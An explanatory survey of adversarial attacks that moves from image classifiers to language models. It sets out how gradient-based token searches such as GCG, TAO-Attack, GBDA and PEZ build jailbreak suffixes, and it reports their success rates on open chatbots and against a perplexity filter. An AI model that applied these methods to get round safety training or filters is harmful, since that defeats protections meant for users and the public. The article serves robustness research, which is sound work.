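# How adversarial attacks and randomized smoothing carry over from images to text

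## Images, tokens and embeddings

An adversarial example is an input changed, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the textbook case, a picture of a panda with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person sees the same panda, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) gives an incorrect label.

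Researchers developed most of the methods for producing such inputs, and for defending against them, on images in the 2010s. Images suit these methods because they consist of numbers that an attacker can change by any small amount, whereas text consists of separate symbols that can't be adjusted this way. Language models therefore required new versions of gradient-based attacks, training on attacked inputs, and randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and uses the vote or average as the output. Much of this work operates on embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that a language model looks up for each piece of text before it computes anything else.

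The idea predates deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date early instances to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient optimization produces adversarial examples efficiently. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

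### Two attacks on an image classifier

To a classifier f, an image is a vector x of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The quantity ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²) is the L2 distance between the two images, which is the straight-line distance in n dimensions. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated one with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network and every image they tried, it found an adversarial image that people could hardly tell from the original. They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the network still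 classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that also yields an attack that needs much less computation. They used the L-infinity limit on the change η, ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ| ≤ ε, which lets every colour value move by at most ε. If the model only computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, an attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·a·n, where a is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. With 1,000 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum moves by 1 although no value moves by more than 0.01.

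Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough near a given image for the same recipe to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method is one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The attacker runs the model once, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image rather than the weights, and moves every value in the image by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this attack gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

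A single long step trusts the linear picture over the whole distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard alternative. It takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any point outside the limit to the nearest allowed point. For an L-infinity limit, Π clips each value to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit.

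The choice of distance determines which attacks a result covers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale used to store colours. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, rules out that attack but allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range.

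### From a sentence to a list of vectors

A language model also receives numbers, but text has to be converted into them first. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the steps exactly. (The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.) A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word, word piece or character sequence from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Splitting text into single characters makes sequences very long, while splitting it into whole words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves new words without an entry. Tokenizers now usually use common word segments, such as "ing" and "pre", along with frequent whole words. Each token has an index in the vocabulary, called its token ID, so "The film was good" might become the four integers 12, 407, 33 and 891.

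The model then swaps every integer for a vector. It holds a table W with one column of d real numbers, one embedding, per vocabulary entry, and training sets these numbers along with the rest of the weights. For token ID v the model reads off column v. The same operation has an algebraic form, which matters for attacks. Let h be the one-hot vector for v, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at position v and 0 elsewhere. Then

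e = W h

picks out exactly that column. In many models a second vector, which encodes the token's position, joins the first by addition. The four-word sentence has become four vectors, and the model never consults the integers again.

After the lookup, a text model uses operations such as matrix multiplication, addition and exponentials, so gradients pass through them as they do in an image classifier. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, therefore write a text model as an embedding layer followed by a differentiable remainder. Anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change in any coordinate of any embedding would affect the loss. The lookup is the only step that stops gradients from reaching the text. Token IDs are numbered arbitrarily, so going from token 890 to token 891 is not a small change in the input, and a derivative with respect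 to a token ID has no meaning.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) applied gradient attacks to a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, using a 10,000-word dictionary and 128-dimensional embeddings. They could compute the gradient but could not simply follow it, because "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". Instead, they replaced a word in the review with the dictionary word whose embedding lay closest to the direction the gradient indicated, and repeated this with other words until the label flipped. Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of 71.06, was enough to make the model misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" instead of "I wouldn't rent this one". A reader would notice the change but still understand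 that the reviewer disliked the film.

### Three properties that text lacks

The image attacks above rely on three properties of pixels: every point near an image is also a valid image, images a small distance apart look similar, and the attacker can apply a gradient step without modifying it.

Stored images are also discrete, since each colour value has only 256 levels, but the levels are ordered and close together. A limit of 8/255 normally leaves 17 levels for each value, and rounding a computed change to the nearest level shifts it by half a level at most. Token embeddings are not spaced this finely. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the L-infinity distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The median distance was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The perturbations studied in the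 paper were around 0.001, so a box of that size around any token's embedding contains no other token. An attacker can still run projected gradient descent successfully on the embeddings, but the resulting vectors don't correspond to tokens, so no user can type them.

Whether small distances are harmless depends on how one measures distance between texts. For two sequences of equal length, the L0 distance is the number of positions at which they differ; Papernot and colleagues suggested this count as a norm for sequences. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and it handles unequal lengths. The two can differ greatly. Adding one word to the front of a hundred-word review gives an edit distance of 1, but shifts every later word, so nearly every position differs in a position-by-position comparison.

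Two texts can be close by either measure and still differ in meaning. If each word is one token, "the film was good" and "the film was not good" are an edit distance of 1 apart, the smallest possible, but the second sentence reverses the first, so a classifier should change its answer. For images, Szegedy and colleagues could assume that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Even for images, this is only approximately true. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label. In short texts, though, exceptions are very common.

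Distance between embeddings is an unreliable guide to whether two words mean the same thing, because related words have neighbouring vectors and opposites are related. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, listed nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The five nearest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest to "east" was "west". Such vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in almost identical contexts. The embedding tables of language models also place opposites near each other, according to *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which gives the example of "hot" and "cold" sharing a region because both concern temperature. In Pythia, a family of open language models, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic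 Relations?* (2026) found that the similarity of two words' vectors separated synonyms from antonyms modestly at the embedding layer and not at all in later layers. Yuan and colleagues had to check their attack's output against a dictionary database and discard antonyms, since a swap of "good" for "bad" would otherwise have counted as a success.

A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how a gradient step can fail to produce an adversarial text. Suppose "good" is at (0.80, 0.30), "bad" is at (0.70, 0.10), every other word is far away, and the loss rises as both coordinates fall. One signed step of size 0.05 from "good" leads to (0.75, 0.25), which is not a word's embedding. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding (turning a free vector back into a real token) undoes the attack. A step of 0.10 leads to (0.70, 0.20), which rounds to "bad". This changes the text, but it also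 changes the correct label, so the result is not an adversarial example.

The gradient is also less reliable over longer steps. It describes the loss accurately only close to the point where the attacker computed it, and the error of this linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance. In BERT-tiny, moving to even the closest token is a step 30 times longer than a perturbation of 0.001, so the error is on the order of 900 times larger. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that the smallest possible perturbation of a token is to replace it with a nearest neighbour. Yuan and colleagues criticize attacks that choose a replacement word from one gradient computation, because the jump can leave the region where the linear estimate holds.

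Limiting how far an attacker may change the input is harder to justify for chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that image researchers needed a distance limit because the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, since the correct label changes too. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt, so a jailbreaker does not have to stay close to an original text and can write anything of any length. L0 and edit distance still make sense when an attacker adds a few tokens to a fixed request, but this covers only a fraction of what a real user could try.

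### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

How much an attack reveals about a model's robustness depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence being tested. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they wanted. Work on image classifiers more often reports the complement, accuracy under attack.

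Both numbers depend on how hard the attacker tried. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on attacked images and then attacked it with increasing effort, always within the same L-infinity limit of 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% after a single signed-gradient step. Projected gradient descent lowered it to 93.2% with 40 steps and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst possible attack. They had some reason to think 89.3% was close to that accuracy, because when they restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five test images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that gradient-based attacks could still miss isolated points with much higher loss.

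Their CIFAR-10 model fared worse, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack limited to 8/255. Progress since then has been slow. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have 27% to 64% accuracy under attack at the same limit.

Weak tests can make defences for language models look much stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but adaptive attacks, both automated and human, raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. The original tests had relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on generic, underpowered searches.

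A certificate is a different kind of evidence. It is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's output:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ R

The largest R for which the guarantee can be proved is the certified radius of that input. A valid certificate holds against all attacks within that radius, including ones not yet invented, whereas stronger attacks can only lower a model's measured accuracy under attack. Any flaw in the distance measure also affects the certificate. If a sentiment classifier labels "the film was good" positive with a certified L0 radius of 1, it must also label "the film was bad" positive. A certificate over arbitrary word swaps is therefore useful only when the text is long enough, or the task redundant enough, that a few words should not determine the answer.

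Because text is discrete, the defender faces a finite number of possible changes, which is not the case with images. A 20-token text with BERT-tiny's vocabulary allows 610,420 single-token replacements, and a computer can certify a radius of 1 by running the model on all of them. Allowing two replacements adds about 177 billion cases. Beyond a radius of one or two, a certificate needs an argument that covers all the altered texts without running the model on each.

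## Using gradients to choose replacement tokens

Trying every possible single-token replacement is feasible for a short text and a tiny classifier but far too slow for a large language model, especially when the attack needs many successive replacements. A single gradient computation estimates how every replacement would change the loss, so the attacker can run the model on only the most promising ones. The attacker uses the gradient only to rank replacements, so the text always consists of real tokens and requires no rounding.

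### The score for a swap

Suppose one position in the text holds token u, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The attacker can only jump from the embedding of u to the embedding of some other token v. If the loss were linear, this jump would change it by

ΔL(u → v) ≈ g · (e_v − e_u)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. An attacker who wants a particular output lowers the loss for that output and looks for the most negative scores. One who wants any wrong label raises the loss for the correct label and looks for the most positive.

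The same score follows from one-hot vectors. The embedding is e = W h, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for v is g · e_v, which gives

g · (e_v − e_u) = (∇ₕL)_v − (∇ₕL)_u

Replacing token u with v subtracts 1 from the one-hot vector at u and adds 1 at v. The score is the slope of the loss along that change, (∇ₕL)_v − (∇ₕL)_u. The second term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so an attacker can rank the candidates for that position by (∇ₕL)_v alone. Scoring every token at every position takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one matrix multiplication.

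### When the gradient prefers the worse token

If the loss is (x − 1)² + y² and the current token's embedding is (0, 0), the loss starts at 1 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so the loss falls as x increases. Candidate A, at (1, 0.2), has a predicted change of −2 and a true loss of 0.04, close to the minimum of 0. Candidate B, at (3, 0), has a predicted change of −6 but a true loss of 4. An attacker who picks the candidate with the largest predicted decrease chooses B, which raises the loss from 1 to 4.

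The gradient points in the right direction, but B overshoots the minimum at x = 1. For this loss, the estimate's error equals the squared length of the jump, which is 1.04 for A and 9 for B. The predicted drop of 6 for B is impossible, because the loss starts at 1 and cannot go below 0.

Projected gradient descent avoids such overshooting by taking short steps, but a text attacker can't do this because no token lies partway to B. The attacker can instead run the model on both candidates and compare the true losses. Successive methods from 2017 to 2023 relied more and more on this check.

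### From HotFlip to GCG

Papernot and colleagues had already matched words to the direction of the gradient. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) instead predicted how much each possible swap would change the loss. Their main target was a news classifier that read text one character at a time. Inserting or deleting a character shifts the later characters of a word, so they treated each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. To combine several changes, they used beam search, which keeps a handful of the best altered texts at each step rather than only one. The search recomputed the gradient after each change but ranked texts by their predicted losses.

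The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles while altering at most 10% of the characters, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. People could still read the altered articles, and their median accuracy in labelling articles fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Word swaps succeeded much less often. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words. They found just 41 adversarial film reviews under these rules, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

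In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added a short sequence of tokens before the original text, which they left unchanged. They wanted one sequence that worked on any input, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts before scoring replacement tokens. For each position in the sequence, they took the tokens with the best scores and used beam search to compare them by the true loss on the batch. They also tried projected gradient descent, but found that the search converged faster with the linear score.

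Wallace and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three unrelated words to the start of each review. They excluded words that express sentiment, because those would have made the task trivial. They also attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When they added "nobody" to the start of the second sentence, one model labeled as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the original second sentence followed from the first. The attack exposed a bias in the training data, where "nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction.

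The same search can improve a model's performance. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) looked for extra tokens to help a language model answer correctly in a fill-in-the-blank format. Each step of the search chose one position, shortlisted the k tokens with the best scores, ran the model with each of them on a fresh batch of examples, and kept the best. Without further training, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, reached 91.4% accuracy on film reviews with the resulting prompt, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten one.

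Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adapted this search to chatbots as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a block of tokens, usually at the end of a request, and picks a target text for the start of the reply. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

L = −log p(target | request + added tokens)

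For a harmless example, let the target be the word "bananas" in reply to a question about the weather. GCG repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every added position.
2. For each of these positions, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw a batch of single-token swaps at random, choosing first a position and then a token from its shortlist.
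4. Run the model on every swap in the batch and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

In the toy case above, a shortlist of two contains both A and B, and the last step selects A if the random draw includes it. GCG makes the best swap in the batch even if that swap raises the loss.

The only major difference between GCG and AutoPrompt's search is that GCG's batch covers all positions instead of one chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues compared the two on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, with the same number of model runs per step. GCG made the model produce a specified string exactly in 88% of cases, and AutoPrompt did so in 25%. Some positions are much more worth changing than others, and a search that fixes the position first spends many steps on poor ones. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) tracked GCG for 1,000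 iterations and found that the best swaps were usually at positions where the current token's own gradient entry was positive. This happens because the score formula subtracts that entry, so a positive value lowers the predicted loss of every replacement at that position.

GCG's success still varies widely between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested standard GCG on five open chatbots from 2023 and 2024, using 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 94% of the requests with Mistral-7B, 91% with Vicuna-7B, 45% with Qwen2.5-7B, 40% with Llama-2-7B and 11% with DeepSeek's 7B model.

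### How well the score ranks tokens

GCG's check of the true loss takes a great deal of computation. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 256,000 model runs per request with GCG's original settings. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that a model mishandles, says AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches because the linear estimate is inaccurate for distant tokens.

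Li and colleagues measured how well the predicted ranking of shortlisted tokens agreed with the ranking by true change in loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This result covers only tokens that the gradient had already selected. A score could separate good tokens from bad across the whole vocabulary and still order the best few hundred almost at random.

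A harmless use of GCG suggests that this is roughly what happens. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They took intermediate texts from earlier GCG runs, sampled new swaps from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, and recorded which ones increased the activation. Among these tokens, those near the top were little more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they sampled from the entire vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens improved the text more often. The gradient also consistently ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

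GCG's results depend on luck because its ranking of replacement tokens is noisy and it keeps only one text at a time. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text for each feature. The gap between the best and worst final activations was typically 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.

### Direction and distance

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, trace part of the problem to the score itself. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

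g · (e_v − e_u) = ‖g‖ · ‖e_v − e_u‖ · cos θ

A token can therefore get a good score because it lies in the right direction or because it is far away. If we add a candidate C at (1.5, 3) to the toy case, its predicted change is −3, better than A's −2, even though the jump to C goes mostly sideways. The true loss at C is 9.25.

TAO-Attack considers direction first. For each position, it shortlists the tokens whose jumps make the smallest angle with the downhill direction, −g. It then samples from this shortlist, favouring tokens with larger predicted decreases in loss, and checks the true loss as GCG does. This would put C last. It wouldn't demote B, which is too far away, because B lies exactly downhill. Li and colleagues instead address distance by adding a penalty proportional to the length of the jump when they rank the shortlisted tokens. The table applies both rules to the toy case, with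 a penalty weight of 3.

| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | Cosine with downhill direction (higher is better) | Score with distance penalty (lower is better) | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0.2) | −2 | 0.98 | 1.06 | −0.96 |
| B (3, 0) | −6 | 1.00 | 3.00 | +3 |
| C (1.5, 3) | −3 | 0.45 | 7.06 | +8.25 |

With the penalty, A ranks first only if the weight is above about 2. A very large weight would favour the nearest token, whatever its direction.

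In real attacks, both corrections have helped modestly. When Xu and colleagues changed only the selection rule, success rose from 55% to 65% and the average number of iterations fell from 702 to 620. Adding a new loss function that also penalised refusals raised success to 100%, so most of TAO-Attack's advantage came from the loss function. Li and colleagues later compared the whole attack with GCG on five models, using equal budgets. TAO-Attack averaged 66.7% and GCG 65.8%. TAO-Attack was well ahead on Llama-2-7B but behind on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

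The distance penalty raised the agreement between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285. A better ranking helps less when the attacker checks many swaps, because computing each swap's true loss lets the attacker reject those the gradient ranked too highly. Li and colleagues combined the penalty with two smaller changes, sampling better-ranked tokens more often and never testing the same text twice. On Llama-2-7B, the combination raised the attack's success rate from 65.5% to 67.2% with GCG's original batch size, and from 58.2% to 66.0% with batches one eighth as large.

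### Predicting the gradient, or doing without it

If the check can correct so many mistakes, a rough guess at the gradient might be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skipped the backward pass and predicted its result from the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes for each token in its intermediate layers:

ĝ = A h + b

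Here h is a hidden state, not a one-hot vector. The matrix A and the vector b were fitted by linear regression on hidden states and true gradients collected from GCG runs. The attack then used the predicted gradient ĝ to select candidate swaps and the true loss to choose which one to keep.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded about as often with predicted gradients as with exact ones: 50.9% versus 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% versus 17.2% on Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% versus 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. These differences are within the margin of error. Wherever the attacks worked at all, the predicted version produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second, but an attacker has to fit a new predictor for each model, objective and type of prompt. Success rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, Ciosek and colleagues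 recorded 0% for ordinary GCG against Qwen3-4B, whereas Li and colleagues, who counted the best of ten results per request, recorded 47.7%.

The predictions were not especially accurate. When Ciosek and colleagues used them to move embeddings directly, without choosing among candidates to correct the errors, ten steps of projected gradient descent on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for exact gradients. GCG still works with the same rough predictions, so it may not need gradients at all. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they did not include a version that draws candidates at random and then checks the true loss. The random baseline only added random tokens, without any search.

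*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares searches with and without gradients on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model rates as improbable text. Like GCG, the paper's attack changes tokens and checks the true loss, but it proposes the changes without gradients. Within 100 steps it succeeded on 88.0% of 50 prompts, averaged over three random seeds. Restoring gradient-based selection lowered the average to 42.7% and required an extra forward and backward pass at every step.

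This is striking evidence against gradients, but it comes from one model and one filter. The three runs with gradients had success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, compared with 90%, 88% and 86% without them, so the average of 42.7% is very uncertain. The filter also puts gradients at a disadvantage because its decision to pass or block a prompt has no useful gradient. The gradient therefore reflects only the model behind the filter and can favour tokens that lower the model's loss but get the prompt blocked. Chen and colleagues give non-differentiable defences as a reason for dropping gradients. The filter clearly mattered in this test, since their attack succeeded only 8.0% of the time when it ignored the filter and optimised against the unprotected model. The result could be different for an undefended model.

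Other methods get their candidate tokens from language models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model, partly because of the error in the linear estimate. The diffusion model has learned to reconstruct corrupted text, so it proposes tokens that fit their context. On their harmless task, where no filter interfered, Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a gradient-free beam search over tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG found a stronger activation for 56.4% of 486 features. It did better in the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Their own method starts with a beam search and then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%.

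## Attacks that optimise mixtures of tokens

GCG changes one token per step, whereas an attack on an image adjusts every pixel at once. Several text attacks also update all positions at once by using a relaxation, which replaces the choice among discrete tokens with continuous variables. The attacker optimises these variables with ordinary gradient descent and converts them to real tokens during the search or after it. Many of these attacks use soft tokens, which are weighted mixtures of tokens that a model can process but a user cannot type.

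Optimising continuous vectors is much easier than searching over discrete tokens. In a harmless experiment, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looked for 20 extra inputs that would make small chatbots answer in German. When the inputs could be any vectors, 150 steps of gradient descent found ones that made Gemma-2-2B answer 97% of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answer 93%. A search limited to real tokens did worse.

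### Free vectors, mixtures and distributions

The attacks differ in what they can put at each position. The least restrictive option is a free vector, which can be any list of d real numbers, however far from the embeddings of real tokens.

A mixture is a list of weights w₁, …, w_V, one for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. No weight is negative, and together they sum to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

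e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_V e_V = W w

This is the usual embedding lookup with w in place of the one-hot vector h. The set of all such weight lists is called the simplex. For three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the one-hot vectors. A mixture's embedding always lies within the region that the token embeddings enclose, but it can be far from all of them. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so many different mixtures give the model the same vector.

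A distribution uses the same V numbers as probabilities. The attacker draws one token for each position, so the model receives real text. The attacker aims to minimise the average loss over many draws.

Free vectors, mixtures and distributions can reach different losses even with a vocabulary of two tokens, whose one-dimensional embeddings are −1 and 1. If the loss is e², where e is the embedding, both tokens have a loss of 1. An equal mixture lies at 0 and has a loss of 0, which no text can match. An equal distribution has an average loss of 1, because every draw is one of the two tokens. If the loss is (e − 5)² instead, a free vector can reach a loss of 0 at e = 5, while no mixture or distribution can do better than the token at 1, whose loss is 16.

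The average loss over real texts can never be lower than the loss of the best real text, so searching over distributions doesn't lead the attacker towards optima that text can't reach, as the other two searches can. But drawing a token is a discrete choice, which blocks gradients just as the embedding lookup does.

### GBDA: making random draws differentiable

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way round this obstacle for text classifiers. In their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), every position has one adjustable score θ for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

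π_j = exp(θ_j) / Σ_v exp(θ_v)

To pass gradients through the draw, they used the Gumbel-softmax, a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). It starts from an exact recipe for sampling, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out step by step. For each token, draw a number u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_j = −log(−log u_j). The token with the largest θ_j + g_j is then a correct random draw from π. All the randomness now sits in the noise, and the only operation that blocks gradients is picking the largest value. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that operation with a softmax at temperature T:

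π̃_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

Suppose the noisy scores of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 10 the weights are nearly even (0.37, 0.33, 0.30). At T = 1 they are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and at T = 0.2 the first token has more than 99% of the weight. GBDA feeds these mixtures to the model and adjusts the scores θ by gradient descent. Because the model receives mixtures during this search, the loss only approximates the average loss over real texts. GBDA then samples up to 100 real texts from π, stopping when one fools the classifier.

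GBDA borrows its loss from an image attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. This margin loss compares the classifier's output φ for the correct label y with its output for the strongest wrong label:

L = max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0)

The loss reaches zero once the wrong label leads by κ, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing the lead further. The image attack also limits the distance from the original image. Guo and colleagues had to replace this limit for text, and used two penalties instead. One penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other penalises loss of similarity to the original, as measured by a language model's internal vectors. Both can be computed on mixtures of tokens, so gradients pass through them too. The search begins close to the original text. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the two starting values they used give each original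 token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

In 2021, GBDA lowered the accuracy of a news classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, from 95.1% to 2.5%, and that of a film-review classifier based on GPT-2 from 93.8% to 7.6%. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the attack transfers to other models. They optimised the distribution on GPT-2 alone, then drew samples from it until a separate BERT classifier of Yelp reviews misclassified one. This lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 2.6%, with an average of 43 queries.

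Some of these successful attacks probably changed the correct answer. The similarity scores were mostly above 0.8 out of 1, but one published example replaces "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits. The task was to decide whether that sentence contradicted a passage saying that pesticide levels should stay within official limits. Without the negation, "contradiction" is no longer clearly the right label. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens.

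### What temperature does

A low temperature makes every draw nearly one-hot, but it doesn't make the attack settle on one token. If two tokens have equal scores, the draws switch at random between nearly one-hot vectors for each. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) criticise GBDA because nothing in the Gumbel-softmax encourages the underlying distribution to settle on one token. When they applied GBDA to chatbots, it hardly raised the probability of the target reply.

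Without noise, temperature would matter even less. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), which uses a softmax relaxation to choose tokens that represent images, proves that the lowest achievable loss is the same at every fixed temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling all the scores, which the optimiser can undo by halving the scores, so temperature changes only the path of the search. With the Gumbel-softmax, rescaling the scores doesn't rescale the noise, so it can't cancel a change in temperature.

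Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, returned to the Gumbel-softmax and lowered the temperature during the search. Their attack, Soft-GCG, first lets many tokens interact, then gradually forces each position towards a single token. They tried a steady decrease and a schedule that keeps the temperature high for half the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The attack then takes the highest-scoring token at each position instead of sampling, and GCG can refine the result. They also adapted the margin loss so that each token of the target reply has to score higher than its closest competitor. They report that Soft-GCG was 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often, although larger models resisted it within the study's limited computing budget.

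### PEZ: gradients from real text, applied to free vectors

Free vectors are simple to optimise, but the nearest real tokens may affect the model quite differently. One remedy is to round after every step:

P ← Round(P − η ∇L(P))

P is the list of vectors, η is the step size, and Round replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that this search can stall when neighbouring embeddings are far apart. In the earlier example with "good" and "bad", a signed step of 0.05 rounds back to "good", so every later step starts from the same place and also rounds back to "good".

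Their method, PEZ, keeps the free vectors and uses the rounded ones only to compute the gradient:

P′ = Round(P)

P ← P − γ ∇L(P′)

In the same example, PEZ again computes the second gradient at "good", but applies it to the free vector, which has kept the progress of the first step. After both steps, the free vector has moved far enough to round to "bad". Steps too small to change the text on their own accumulate until they change it, which also averages out some of the noise in individual gradients.

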